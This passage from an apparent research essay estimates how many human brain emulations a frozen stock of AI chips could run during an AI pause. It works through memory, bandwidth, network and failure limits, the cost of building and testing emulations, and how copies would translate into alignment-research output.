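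The calculation also assumes that every chip works at its peak speed, but the Digital Brain's chips ran far below theirs. At a tenth of peak speed, the 16-bit neuron updates would take 110 microseconds and the emulation would fall behind real time.

Starting work on a GPU takes time too. Senk, Kurth and colleagues (2025), in *Constructive community race*, point out that simulation programs usually launch several separate jobs on the GPU at every step, and that each launch took at least 2.5 microseconds on one Nvidia system. GeNN, a widely used simulator, makes four launches per step in their benchmark. Those launches take at least 10 microseconds, which limits GeNN to about ten times human speed, however small the network. An emulation that spent 10 microseconds per step on launches and 11 on neurons would miss the 20-microsecond deadline for five times human speed, unless its programmers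 could cover several steps with one launch.

The limit of five applies only when each copy has 20,000 chips. With 80,000 chips per copy, the 16-bit neuron updates would take less than 3 microseconds, but the stock would hold a quarter as many copies.

### How much speed the memory allows

Memory bandwidth sets a tighter limit than arithmetic. Nvidia rates an H100's memory at 3.35 terabytes per second (the earlier estimates rounded this down to 3), so 20,000 H100s can move at most 67 petabytes per second. Scattered access cuts that to between 10% and 30% of the maximum, or 7 to 20 petabytes per second.

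An emulation with all its synapses needs about 11 petabytes per second of bandwidth at human speed if each neuron fires once a second. Running it N times faster takes N times the bandwidth, because the same spikes arrive in less time. The bandwidth of 20,000 chips would be enough to run it at 0.6 to 1.8 times human speed, but it would not fit in their memory. Deleting 54% of the synapses would make it fit and cut the traffic at human speed to 5 petabytes per second.

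| Version | H100s | Top speed at 1 spike per second | Top speed at 3 spikes per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54% of synapses deleted | 20,000 | 1.3 to 4.0 | 0.4 to 1.3 |
| All synapses, 16-bit numbers | 44,000 | 1.4 to 4.1 | 0.5 to 1.4 |
| All synapses, 32-bit numbers for learning | 55,000 | 1.7 to 5.1 | 0.6 to 1.7 |

Deleting synapses makes room for more copies but hardly changes their top speed, because it reduces the traffic and the number of chips in the same proportion. The firing rate affects top speed much more. At three spikes per second, an emulation barely exceeds human speed even in the best case, and in the worst case it would need more chips than its memory requires just to match human speed.

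These figures count 32 bytes of traffic per synapse, although the 16-bit versions store only about 21. If the program moved only those 21 bytes, the top speeds in the first two rows could rise by up to half.

Another omission works in the opposite direction. The traffic so far is all for synapses, but the program must also read and rewrite the neurons' own state. Five compartments with four changing values each come to 80 bytes per neuron in 32-bit numbers, or about 340 megabytes per chip, several times what an H100 can keep in its on-chip cache. Reading and writing all of that 10,000 times a second would take

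8.6 × 10^10 neurons × 160 bytes × 10,000 ≈ 138 petabytes per second

which is twice the peak bandwidth of 20,000 H100s. The program would have to load each neuron once and advance it by several steps before moving on. With ten steps per load, the traffic falls to 14 petabytes per second, about a fifth of the peak, since this data at least sits in order. Adding it to the synapse traffic lowers the range for the 20,000-chip emulation from between 1.3 and 4 to roughly 1 to 2.

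A free speed-up of one to four times is therefore reasonable if neurons fire about once a second, though the upper end depends on efficient memory access and little neuron traffic. Existing software is much slower. The Digital Brain's running time implies that one emulation at human speed would need 400,000 to 1 million H100s. If W is that large and M is 44,000, M ÷ W is between 0.04 and 0.11. On the fewest chips per copy, such an emulation would run at about a tenth of human speed or less, and even reaching human speed would mean running fewer copies.

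### Network delays, and the brain's own

Even the shortest message between chips takes time. Senk and colleagues give about 5 microseconds for an older InfiniBand link, the standard connection between supercomputer nodes, and 0.5 microseconds for a modern one. Feng and colleagues measured 1.07 microseconds for a single hop on LineShine, and a message crossing a large machine may need several hops. At five times human speed, a step is long enough for about nineteen hops. At a hundred times, it lasts 1 microsecond, which is too short for even one. djbinder concludes that no number of chips would allow speeds beyond that point.

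This is too strict, because spikes in a brain also take time to arrive. If a spike needs 2 milliseconds to reach its target, the computer has twenty 0.1-millisecond steps to deliver it. *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (Wang, Theilman and colleagues, 2025) used this delay in a reference simulation of a fruit fly's brain, updating the neurons every 0.1 milliseconds but exchanging spikes only once every millisecond, since every connection in the model had a delay of 1.8 milliseconds. At a hundred times human speed, an emulation that exchanges spikes once every simulated millisecond has 10 microseconds per exchange, enough for about nine hops on LineShine.

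The delays in a real brain vary widely, and the shortest in CerebroSim is a single step. But the shortest delays mostly belong to connections between neighbouring neurons, which can share a chip. The longer delays let CerebroSim send some spikes early.

Overlapping communication with computation hides the delay only while the chips have enough computing to do. When Feng and colleagues simulated half a brain, going from 2,304 nodes to 9,216 gave 93% of the speed-up that perfect scaling would have given. Going from 2,304 to 18,432 gave 71%, because the program could no longer hide the communication delay. Eight times the hardware made the simulation less than six times faster. An emulation that spreads its neurons over ever more chips to gain speed will run into the same problem.

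The volume of messages also grows with speed. With neurons placed at random, each chip receives 69 gigabytes of spikes per second at human speed and would receive 276 gigabytes per second at four times that speed. The link carries only about 50 gigabytes per second, so the program would have to keep more than four-fifths of the traffic inside the chips. Golosio and colleagues reduce traffic in a similar way in a model of several brain areas. They keep each area on one GPU, because neurons connect more densely within an area than between areas. A human cortical area has too many neurons for that, since a chip in this emulation holds only 4.3 million. Each area would have to be split across several chips, and many of its dense local connections would then run between chips.

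Even a perfect network would not raise the speed limits set by arithmetic and memory. Exchanging spikes less often gives the messages more time to arrive, but the chips still have to update every neuron and fetch the data for every synapse a spike reaches.

### Small networks that run faster than life

Some simulations run faster than real time. The best studied is a model of the circuit under one square millimetre of cortical surface, with about 80,000 neurons and 300 million synapses. When it appeared in 2014, simulating one second of activity took several minutes. Senk and colleagues compare the groups that have since competed to run it faster.

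| Hardware | Year | Speed relative to life |
|---|---|---|
| One Nvidia V100 GPU | 2018 | 0.5 |
| SpiNNaker, a machine built for spiking networks | 2019 | 1 |
| IBM INC-3000, 345 reconfigurable chips | 2022 | 4 |
| One Nvidia RTX 4090 gaming card | 2023 | 3.7 |
| neuroAIx, 35 reconfigurable chips | 2023 | 20 |

The reconfigurable chips are field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), whose circuits an engineer can rewire for a particular task. The neuroAIx team designed circuits that fetch synapses without a general processor, and added long-distance links so spikes cross the cluster in few hops. Senk and colleagues think newer FPGAs could run this model at a hundred times real time. They expect even ten times real time to be difficult on ordinary processors and GPUs without much better algorithms.

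A human brain has as many synapses as about 570,000 of these circuits. At the density of the neuroAIx cluster, holding them would take 20 million FPGAs, and the long-range connections between circuits would slow the simulation. An existing, smaller model of the macaque visual system joins 32 areas, each an adapted copy of the circuit, and Senk and colleagues describe its speed as "far from real time".

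The benchmark is also easier than an emulation because it does not include learning. Senk and colleagues expect long-term plasticity to slow these simulations down, and say it is still not feasible in larger models. The accuracy tests also do not depend on individual synapses, since replacing every synapse's strength with the average for its group leaves the measured correlations unchanged. A program can therefore pass while regenerating its synapses from a seed. The IBM run regenerated its synapses this way, but an emulation could not.

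Fly brains are a better test of real wiring. According to *FPGAFly* (2026), the usual software simulates a fly's brain 4.4 to 14 times slower than real time, although the brain has about one 600,000th as many neurons as a human's. Wang and colleagues ran the same kind of model on 12 of Intel's Loihi 2 chips, which keep each neuron's data next to the circuit that updates it. It ran orders of magnitude faster than on conventional hardware. The advantage was greatest when few neurons were firing, and their test simulated sugar feeding, which involves only a few hundred neurons. The synapses were fixed, and the team had merged the brain's 50 million synapses into 15 million connections to save space.

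*Implementation of a 12-Million Hodgkin-Huxley Neuron Network on a Single Chip* (Ahn, 2020) compares the speed of two sizes of the same design on a single FPGA. The version with a million neurons took 2.6 seconds to simulate each second of brain time, and the version with 12 million took 125 seconds. The larger version was 48 times slower because it had 12 times as many neurons but room for only a quarter as many of the circuits that update them. Both versions included learning, but each neuron had only 50 synapses, compared with about 2,000 per neuron in a human brain.

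### Analogue chips

The largest speed-ups come from analogue neuromorphic chips, which physically imitate neurons instead of calculating their behaviour. Each neuron is a small electrical circuit whose voltage rises, leaks and fires much as a living neuron's does, but far more quickly because the circuit is tiny. *Demonstrating the Advantages of Analog Wafer-Scale Neuromorphic Hardware* (Schmidt, Grübl and colleagues, 2024) reports running a cortical circuit on a system called BrainScaleS-1 at 10,000 times biological speed, covering a year of brain time in 53 minutes.

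Schmidt and colleagues say the speed does not depend on the size of the network. That is true as long as the network fits on the hardware, since every neuron has its own circuit and all the circuits run at once. But the researchers had to shrink the model from 80,000 neurons to 7,712, and from 300 million synapses to 2.4 million, to fit it on a silicon wafer 20 centimetres across. They also left out learning, although the hardware has circuits for it.

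A digital chip can simulate more neurons by updating them in turn, but the simulation then runs more slowly. Analogue circuits cannot do this, as Heinemann and Schemmel (2026) explain in *A Unified Interconnection Network for Chiplet-Based Scaling of the BrainScaleS Neuromorphic System*, so the number of physical circuits limits the size of the network. A BrainScaleS-1 wafer has 43 million synapse circuits. Even if all of them were usable, a human brain would need about 4 million wafers. Those wafers would draw 8 gigawatts at the 2 kilowatts per system that Schmidt and colleagues assume as a worst case.

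Connecting so many wafers would be another problem, because the same network delay takes up more brain time when the circuits run faster. Ilmberger and Schemmel (2025), in *The BrainScaleS-2 multi-chip system*, linked chips of the next generation, which run about 1,000 times faster than the brain. A spike takes 0.9 to 1.3 microseconds to get from one chip to another, or about a millisecond of brain time. Many models can tolerate that delay, and the operator can slow the chips down for those that can't. At 10,000 times the speed of the brain, the same delay would be around 10 milliseconds of brain time, longer than many of the brain's own delays.

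Better links would help. Heinemann and Schemmel have designed one that, in simulation, passes a spike along in as little as 16 billionths of a second, though a finished router would take longer. The shortage of circuits is much harder to fix. Each of these newer chips has 512 neurons and 131,072 synapses. The 120-chip system that Ilmberger and Schemmel describe would have 61,000 neurons and 15 million synapses, fewer than the square millimetre of cortex. A human brain would need 1.3 billion chips. Ilmberger and Schemmel attribute their system's low density largely to reused older parts, so a purpose-built design could do better. But during a freeze, nobody would make new chips of any kind in such numbers unless the treaty made an exception for them.

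Networks smaller than a fly's brain have run a thousand times faster than real time, and a model of a square millimetre of cortex has run twenty times faster. The Digital Brain, the largest network with a published speed, ran at least 65 times slower than real time.

### Choosing between speed and copies

Operators should first run each emulation as fast as the chips that hold it in memory allow. If an emulation needs 44,000 chips for its memory and those chips can run it at three times human speed, running it slower saves no hardware. Operators have to choose between faster copies and more copies only above that speed, where each copy needs additional chips.

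Faster copies suit work in which each step depends on the one before. If a proof would take one mathematician eight years of continuous thought, a copy at four times human speed would finish it in two years, while four copies at normal speed might still need close to eight. Senk and colleagues note that in their own field, running many simulations side by side often does not help, because researchers need the result of one to think of the next.

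Running more copies suits work that can be divided, such as checking a thousand separate arguments. Fewer, faster copies could do this equally well if doubling the speed took exactly twice as many chips, but beyond a certain point it takes more, as Feng and colleagues' half-brain runs show. Copies of several different people can also check one another's judgement, which one fast copy cannot do for itself. The section "From emulation-years to research results" considers how much of alignment research can be divided in this way.

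Some work gains little from speed. If an emulation running at four times human speed has to wait a week for an experiment on an AI model, it experiences four weeks of waiting. Negotiating with living people would be similarly slow. Operators could pause the emulation or give it other work, but the project would finish no sooner.

*Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?* expresses the hope that one could "simply" run alignment researchers faster. In a ten-year pause, each copy would experience forty years at four times human speed and a thousand years at a hundred times. It would experience only one year at a tenth of human speed, which is closer to what present software would allow on memory-sized sets of chips. At that speed, even a team with mostly divisible work might choose to run fewer copies faster, because a researcher with only one year could finish little that takes longer to think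 through.

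## Emulation-years supplied at each level of detail

If emulations run at human speed, the number of emulation-years a stock supplies each year equals the number of emulations it can run at once, which is limited by whichever resource runs out first. The first example is a stock of 20 million H100s, because Epoch AI counts roughly that many H100-equivalents as sold by the end of 2025. Twenty million actual H100s would have 1.34 × 10^21 FLOP/s of general arithmetic, 1.6 exabytes of fast memory, and 60 exabytes per second of memory bandwidth.

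| Kind of emulation | Calculation | Copies at human speed |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed to 10^15 FLOP/s, on tensor cores | 2 × 10^22 ÷ 10^15 | 20 million |
| Compressed to 10^15 FLOP/s, on general arithmetic | 1.34 × 10^21 ÷ 10^15 | 1.3 million |
| Five compartments per neuron, event-driven | 20 million ÷ 20,000 chips | 1,000 |
| Five compartments per neuron, clock-driven | 60 ÷ 27 exabytes per second | 2.2 |
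| Roadmap's electrophysiology level | 1.34 × 10^21 ÷ 10^22 | 0.13 |
| Roadmap's metabolome level | 1.34 × 10^21 ÷ 10^25 | 0.00013 |

A result below one means the compute could run only a single emulation, slower than real time. One year of experience would take about seven and a half calendar years at the electrophysiology level and 7,500 at the metabolome level.

### The supply table

The mid-2026 stock of 30 million H100-equivalents is 1.5 times as large, but multiplying every row by that factor would be wrong, because the real mix of chips has only about 10^21 FLOP/s of general arithmetic and about 3 exabytes of fast memory. The next table uses those totals wherever a row states a requirement in arithmetic or memory. It assumes that the emulations run at human speed and the chips run continuously.

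| Level of detail | One emulation needs | Whole world (30 million) | 10% (3 million) | 1% (300,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed emulation | 10^15 FLOP/s | 1–30 million | 100,000–3 million | 10,000–300,000 |
| Five compartments, event-driven, about half the synapses deleted | 20,000 H100s | 1,500 | 150 | 15 |
| The same with every synapse kept | 44,000–55,000 H100s | 550–680 | 55–68 | 5–7 |
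| Roadmap's spiking network | 10^18 FLOP/s, 10 petabytes | 300 | 30 | 3 |
| Digital Brain's measured cost, scaled up | 400,000–1 million H100s | 30–75 | 3–7.5 | 0.3–0.75 |
| Five compartments, clock-driven | 9 million H100s | 3 | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| Hundreds of compartments, cortex only | 4 × 10^20 FLOP/s | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.025 |
| Electrophysiology | 10^22 FLOP/s | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Metabolome | 10^25 FLOP/s | 10^-4 | 10^-5 | 10^-6 |
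| Proteome | 10^26 FLOP/s | 10^-5 | 10^-6 | 10^-7 |
| States of protein complexes | 10^27 FLOP/s | 10^-6 | 10^-7 | 10^-8 |
| Distribution of complexes | 10^30 FLOP/s | 10^-9 | 10^-10 | 10^-11 |
| Single molecules | 10^43 FLOP/s | 10^-22 | 10^-23 | 10^-24 |

From the electrophysiology level down, the emulations are too slow to be useful in a pause. Even at that level, a year of experience would take ten years with every AI chip on Earth. At the proteome level, the data alone, about 10 exabytes, would not fit in the chips' combined fast memory.

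The 1,500 in the second row is a compromise between the limits set by memory and arithmetic speed. At 1.6 petabytes per copy, the stock's memory would hold about 1,900 copies. At their peak speed for general arithmetic, the chips could run only about 830 copies in 32-bit numbers, or perhaps twice as many in 16-bit.

The Digital Brain's row is the only one based on a measured running time for a whole human-sized network, and even its figures may be too high, because that simulation did not include learning. Its whole-world figure would also be hard to reach, because the fast links an emulation needs in practice require its chips to be at one site. Most of the stock is in smaller data centres that could not contribute unless the software improved. Few sites could hold even one copy at 400,000 chips, and hardly any could at a million. Even Meta's Prometheus had only 760,000 H100-equivalents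 in May 2026, and Epoch AI puts the Anthropic-Amazon campus at New Carlisle at roughly 700,000.

For the same reason, the clock-driven row is almost entirely hypothetical. Nine million chips is about eight times the size that Epoch AI expected the largest data centre to reach in July 2026. If we count the data written back as well as the data read, the whole world could run fewer than two such emulations.

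### How far to trust the compressed row

The compressed row offers thousands of times more copies than any other, but its upper end depends on copies sharing data. An ordinary neural network does about two operations with each weight it loads, a multiplication and an addition, and a 16-bit weight is two bytes. An H100 reading 3.35 terabytes per second for a single copy would therefore do about 3 trillion operations per second, 1/300 of its tensor-core speed. Chatbot services avoid this limit by using each weight they load for many users.

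Copies of one person could share weights in the same way if each stored what it had learned in a separate, much smaller store. If learning changed the weights, as it changes a brain's synapses, each copy would need its own set and about 300 H100s to run it. The world's chips would then support roughly 100,000 compressed copies, a three-hundredth of the number at the top of the row.

Simulating the body and surroundings could add 50% to the compute needed for a mind that runs on 10^15 FLOP/s, but it adds a negligible amount for the detailed models.

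AI chips' capacity to serve many requests at once is growing faster than their peak speed. Darth Sahara (2026), in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, describes an Epoch AI index of this capacity for chips running AI agents, which accounts for memory, links between chips and low-precision arithmetic. By that measure, the total capacity of all AI chips sold grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while their peak 8-bit speed grew 2.6-fold. A compressed emulation that ran like a language model would benefit from most of this growth, so the H100-equivalent count may understate how fast supply is growing. However, the index is theoretical, and when Epoch AI checked it with the model Kimi K3, Nvidia's GB300 reached about half the predicted throughput.

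Nobody has compressed an emulation, so the row is best read as the prize for a research success that nobody can yet schedule.

### Why an earlier table gives different numbers

The sceptical memo that supplies the figure of 20,000 chips also includes a table, which gives a maximum of 900 emulations on all the world's chips at the end of 2025, 2,000 at the end of 2026 and 5,000 at the end of 2027. For 1% of the chips, the maximums are 9, 20 and 50.

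The memo's stocks come from Dean's *Compute Forecast* (April 2025). *Compute Forecast* projected that chips would become 1.35 times more efficient each year, that factories would increase output 1.65 times a year, and that the stock would grow 2.25 times a year. Recent growth has been faster, at 2.6 times a year. The next table repeats the memo's division with Epoch AI's figures, extending that recent growth to the end of 2027.

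| End of year | Forecast stock | Memo's emulations | Stock on Epoch AI's figures | Emulations at 20,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 18 million | 900 | 20 million | 1,000 |
| 2026 | 40 million | 2,000 | 53 million | 2,650 |
| 2027 | 100 million | 5,000 | 138 million | 6,900 |

The last row is the least certain. Epoch AI sees some sign that growth is slowing further, but the evidence is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

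Freezing the chip stock changes the estimate much more than the forecast error does. The memo's figure of 5,000 emulations depends on another year and a half of rapid chip-making after mid-2026, which a pause that froze the stock would prevent. The same method applied to the mid-2026 stock gives 1,500 emulations, and that number falls as chips fail.

The two counts also cover different chips. Dean includes only those with at least about a quarter of an H100's processing performance, which excludes Nvidia's H20. That exclusion hardly matters in a forecast about training AI, but the H20 is among the most useful chips for emulation.

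### Which input matters most

To see which uncertainties matter, take 10% of the world's chips, 20,000 chips per emulation, human speed, and chips in use 80% of the time. That gives

3,000,000 × 0.8 ÷ 20,000 × 1 = 120 emulation-years per year

The 80% allows for breakdowns. If a tenth of the chips fail each year, an emulation on 20,000 chips will lose one every 4.4 hours. Because the chips work in step, each failure stops the whole emulation until its operators swap in a spare and reload the last saved state. If each stop loses an hour, including the experience since the last save, the emulation runs 81% of the time. Temporary faults would lower this further.

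Larger emulations break down more often. An emulation on 400,000 chips would fail every 13 minutes, and if each stop lasted an hour, it would run only 18% of the time. Cutting each stop to ten minutes would raise that to 57%, and the smaller emulation's share to 96%. At the compute requirement measured for the Digital Brain, quick recovery would therefore help almost as much as a large cut in the number of chips.

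The table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Input | Unfavourable value | Emulation-years per year | Favourable value | Emulation-years per year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips per emulation | 1 million | 2.4 | 10,000 | 240 | 100 |
| Share of the world's stock | 1% | 12 | 100% | 1,200 | 100 |
| Speed relative to life | 0.4 | 48 | 5 | 600 | 12.5 |
| Date of the freeze | End of 2025 | 80 | End of 2026 | 212 | 2.7 |
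| Error in the chip count | Two-thirds | 80 | One and a half times | 180 | 2.3 |
| Fraction of time in use | 50% | 75 | 95% | 143 | 1.9 |

The range for the chip count applies the typical error in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* to the whole stock. The range is probably too wide, because errors for individual chips partly cancel out in a total.

The share of compute allotted and the number of chips per emulation each change the number of emulation-years a hundredfold. They are different kinds of uncertainty because governments choose the share and would know it before they began.

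The number of chips an emulation needs depends on the level of detail the brain requires. The range in the table covers only emulations with moderately simple neurons, running on software between today's and the best that seems possible. If the brain required the electrophysiology level, the same 3 million H100-equivalents would supply less than a hundredth of an emulation-year per year. The level of detail is therefore the most important unknown in the estimate, and counting chips more accurately would do almost nothing to reduce that uncertainty.

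The favourable values cannot all hold at once. If an emulation ran on 10,000 chips, each chip would simulate 8.6 million neurons, and updating them would take about 22 microseconds per step even in 16-bit arithmetic. At five times human speed, each step must finish within 20 microseconds. The hardware therefore could not deliver 1,200 emulation-years from a tenth of the stock, which is the total obtained by multiplying the best chip count by the best speed.

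### Costs before any research begins

All these figures assume that working emulations already exist, but building and testing them will require some of the same chips.

Working out the learning rules by simulating the chemistry of synapses could require the most compute. The memo starts from the 2,400 core-hours that simulating ten seconds of one signalling pathway took. It multiplies this by 100 to 1,000 to cover the minutes or hours over which synapses change, and by another 10 to 100 to include the rest of the relevant chemistry. This gives 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP for one virtual measurement, so 10,000 to a million measurements would take 10^26 to 10^30 FLOP.

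The whole mid-2026 stock can do about 3 × 10^28 general operations in a year, so the time needed varies enormously.

| Total for the learning rules | Whole world | 10% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 1 day | 12 days | 4 months |
| 10^27 FLOP | 12 days | 4 months | 3 years |
| 10^28 FLOP | 4 months | 3 years | 32 years |
| 10^29 FLOP | 3 years | 32 years | 320 years |
| 10^30 FLOP | 32 years | 320 years | 3,200 years |

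A programme with 1% of the stock could run only the least compute-intensive cases, and one with 10% could run a mid-range case if it waited three years. The table may be somewhat pessimistic, because the memo also gives its estimate as 100 million to 1 trillion H100-hours, which at 67 trillion FLOP/s is about a quarter of its estimate in operations. However, both estimates assume that the simulation programs have been rewritten for GPUs, which nobody has done. The memo estimates that the cost would be 10 to 100 times higher on ordinary processors.

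Laboratory experiments could leave almost all of the chips free. Researchers would grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them, and then fix them and read out their molecular state. The memo estimates that a million such measurements would cost about $100 million, and 100 million would cost $5–10 billion. The readout destroys the cell, so each experiment captures only one moment, while a simulation records everything that happens. By the memo's guess, simulations might therefore need 10 to 100 times fewer runs. Experiments still look much cheaper with current methods. Their main drawback in a pause would be the delay, since each batch of neurons takes one to three months to mature. The number of measurements either method needs is unknown.

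Turning a scan into a wiring diagram also takes computation. A human brain imaged at a resolution of 10 nanometres fills about 10^21 voxels, the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels. If a neural network used a million operations per voxel (an illustrative figure), tracing one brain would take 10^27 FLOP. Such networks can use tensor cores, so the 1% stock could trace one brain in about six weeks at peak speed. The programme would have to repeat the computation for every person it scanned. The images, about 10 exabytes after compression, could go on ordinary disks.

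The next step is fitting, which means adjusting the model's settings until it behaves like the brain it came from. Zanichelli and colleagues explain that modellers tune these settings to match recorded firing rates, spike timing and responses to stimulation. Where recordings are missing, modellers have to infer the settings from the brain's structure, which leaves many settings undetermined. For a human brain most recordings would be missing, so engineers would probably have to run the emulation many times to find settings that work.

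The emulation time those trials need depends on how long each must last. A thousand one-hour trials use about a tenth of an emulation-year. A thousand one-month trials use 83 emulation-years, more than two-thirds of what 10% of the stock supplies each year in the base case. Short trials may be enough to check that an emulation can see, speak and follow an argument, but mistakes in how it learns could take months to appear.

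Testing the finished emulation has the same problem. The only direct way to find out whether an emulated researcher stays sane and reliable for a year is to let one live through a year. At one or two times human speed, that takes six to twelve months, however many chips are available. Running several copies at once would show how consistent the result was, but the test would take just as long. The operators could put other copies to work in the meantime, but they would be relying on researchers whose judgement they hadn't finished checking.

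Some emulations will fail. Suppose half the people scanned produce usable emulations, and it takes three months of running to tell whether an emulation is usable. The programme would then need an average of six emulation-months to find each usable one. That is a small amount of computing, but a volunteer would have died for each failure, because the scan destroys the brain. Once an emulation has passed, its operators can start any number of copies from the same saved state.

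Those states would be easy to save and inexpensive to store. Saving 1.6 petabytes every hour would take only about 22 megabytes per second from each of 20,000 chips, and the data could sit on disks until needed. Storing a full-sized 4.4-petabyte backup would cost about $88,000 a month at the memo's cloud price of $20 per terabyte. Restarting a copy that has gone wrong is a bigger drawback than the storage bill, because the new copy lacks everything the old one learned after the save.

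Delay is likely to take more from the total than any of the computing bills except the largest ones for learning rules. Consider a ten-year pause with 10% of the mid-2026 stock, 50,000 chips per emulation so that no synapses have to go, and chips in use 80% of the time. With every chip in working order, this would supply 48 emulation-years per year, or 480 over the decade. Now suppose that building the first emulation takes five years, testing it takes another, and a tenth of the surviving chips fail each year without replacement. Research begins with 53% of the chips left and ends with 35%. The four remaining years supply

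48 × (0.9^6 − 0.9^10) ÷ 0.105 ≈ 83 emulation-years

where 0.105 is the continuous rate of loss that matches 10% a year. Replacing the failed chips would raise the total to 192. Extending the pause to twenty years without replacing them would give about 187, so a steady supply of spare chips would be worth slightly more to the programme than another decade.

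## From emulation-years to research results

A human researcher works about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year. An emulation that kept the same timetable would do one researcher-year of work per emulation-year, and its chips would spend the other 6,760 hours simulating someone asleep or off duty. Its operators couldn't simply skip the nights, because an emulated brain would tire as the original did and would probably need sleep to store what it had learned.

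### Restarting rested copies

The economist Robin Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, describes an economy run by emulations and expects them to work perhaps 12 hours of each day they experience. That comes to 4,380 hours a year, or 2.2 researcher-years. A further saving comes from what Hanson calls spurs, copies that start work rested and end, or retire, when the working day is over. The next copy starts from the same rested state, so the chips never have to run through a night. At the limit, every hour is a working hour:

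8,760 ÷ 2,000 ≈ 4.4 researcher-years per emulation-year

Hanson puts the saving from spurs at a factor of two or three, which fits the doubling from 2.2 to 4.4. Restarting would be quick, because an emulation on 20,000 H100s has at most 80 gigabytes to load on each chip, which takes at most 80 seconds at one gigabyte per second.

The drawback is that each copy's memories are lost when it ends, except for what it wrote down. The next copy has to read those notes before it can continue. The table shows the effect for illustrative briefing times.

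| How the emulation works | Time spent on briefing | Researcher-years per emulation-year |
|---|---|---|
| Restarted every hour | 15 minutes | 3.3 |
| Restarted every 8 hours | 1 hour | 3.8 |
| Restarted every 8 hours | 4 hours | 2.2 |
| Never restarted, 12-hour days | None | 2.2 |

If briefing takes half of each copy's life, restarting yields no more work than letting one copy live on, and that copy also remembers what it did. Hanson expects many spur tasks to take about an hour. Such short tasks wouldn't suit a problem someone has worked on for six months, because much of what that person knows, such as which approaches felt promising and why they failed, never gets into the notes.

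Operators could reduce the briefing time by briefing one copy, saving its state, and starting many others from that state. Hanson makes the same point about training. But no known method could merge the copies' memories afterward. The best arrangement is probably one copy that sleeps and learns, plus short-lived copies of it that do the errands. If the running time were split evenly between the long-lived copy and the short-lived ones, and the errands took an hour each with 15 minutes of briefing, the average would be about 2.7 researcher-years per emulation-year.

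All this assumes the copies would cooperate. Hanson thinks emulations would see the end of a short-lived copy as something they had chosen not to remember, rather than as a death. But he is describing a fiercely competitive economy, which would favour people who felt that way. During a pause, there would be only a few volunteers to choose from, and a copy that changed its mind in its last hour might stop working.

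### Why a thousand copies do less than a thousand times the work

Researchers who work on the same problem at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. Economists usually describe this with a formula that Charles Jones introduced in 1995. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write it as

(1 ÷ A) × dA/dt = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

A is the level of technology, so the left side is its growth rate. I is the amount of research effort, and θ is a constant. β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as A rises. λ measures how much progress increases when more people work at once. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress, and if it is below 1, they make less than twice as much.

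Published values of λ differ greatly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 0.75. Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, combined many earlier estimates and found an average of about 0.2, with higher values in studies that measured research effort by labour. They also found some evidence of publication bias. A theoretical model in *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities* (2026) gives 0.5, because researchers must spend more of their time absorbing others' results as the field moves faster.

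| λ | Progress by 10 copies, relative to one | Progress by 1,000 copies, relative to one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 5.6 | 178 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 32 |
| 0.2 | 1.6 | 4 |

At 20,000 chips each, a thousand copies would take two-thirds of the world's AI chips. With an exponent of 0.2, they would make only four times as much progress as one copy.

None of these values comes from alignment research, and λ is hard to measure in any field. Erdil and colleagues report that researchers often can't find a measure of research effort that explains progress significantly better than assuming effort has no effect. The exponent also applies to all the researchers in a field, so copies joining an existing field would increase its progress by a smaller proportion than the table shows.

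When a field expands, it may have to hire less able people. Bloom, Jones and colleagues, in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, allow for this by weighting researchers by their wages, and use a λ of 1 as their benchmark partly for that reason. The thousandth copy of a researcher would be as able as the first, so estimates of λ based on headcounts may be too low for copies.

Duplication would probably be worse, though, because copies of one person would tend to have the same ideas and miss the same mistakes. Suppose a researcher has a blind spot that hides 5% of the flaws in an argument, and an 80% chance of noticing each of the other flaws on each reading. One copy would miss 24% of the flaws on average. Three copies reading separately would miss about 6%, but a thousand would still miss 5%. Adding copies of a second person with an unrelated blind spot of the same size could cut that to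 0.25%.

Even in Hanson's economy, where copying is routine, work teams combine different thinking styles. Hanson also expects copies of the same person to avoid arguing with one another for the sake of unity, which would make them worse at reviewing each other's work. Scanning several people would therefore be very valuable, although each scan would kill a volunteer.

Choosing the right person to copy could make up for some of these losses. In the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, Hanson predicts that most emulations will be copies of the best few hundred humans. If the person copied did three times as much as an average researcher, each of the emulation's years would count as three researcher-years. Operators could also train several copies in different ways and then copy the most successful one.

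There is some evidence that the best scientists are much more productive. *Persistence and Uncertainty in the Academic Career* (2012) found that scientists' output rose less than proportionally with their number of co-authors, but that star scientists got significantly more from their collaborations. The paper attributes this to management skill. If that is right, some of a star's advantage comes from running a team, and a copy would need a good team to reproduce it. The programme would also have to find a star scientist willing to be scanned, probably at the height of their career.

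### What limits each kind of work

Mathematics and theory depend mostly on thinking time, so they would benefit most from emulations. Emulations would also do the kind of thinking that ordinary computers don't. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

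Experiments on AI models also need chips. With training software that reaches 40% of the chips' rated 16-bit speed, 20,000 H100s could complete a 10^24 FLOP training run, the largest MIRI's draft treaty would allow, in about 35 hours. Running one emulation for a year therefore takes as much chip time as about 250 of the largest permitted training runs.

Whether that would be a good trade depends on how far thinking can replace experiments. A careful researcher can design better experiments and run fewer of them, but at some point an idea has to be tested. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this with the formula

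F = (γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

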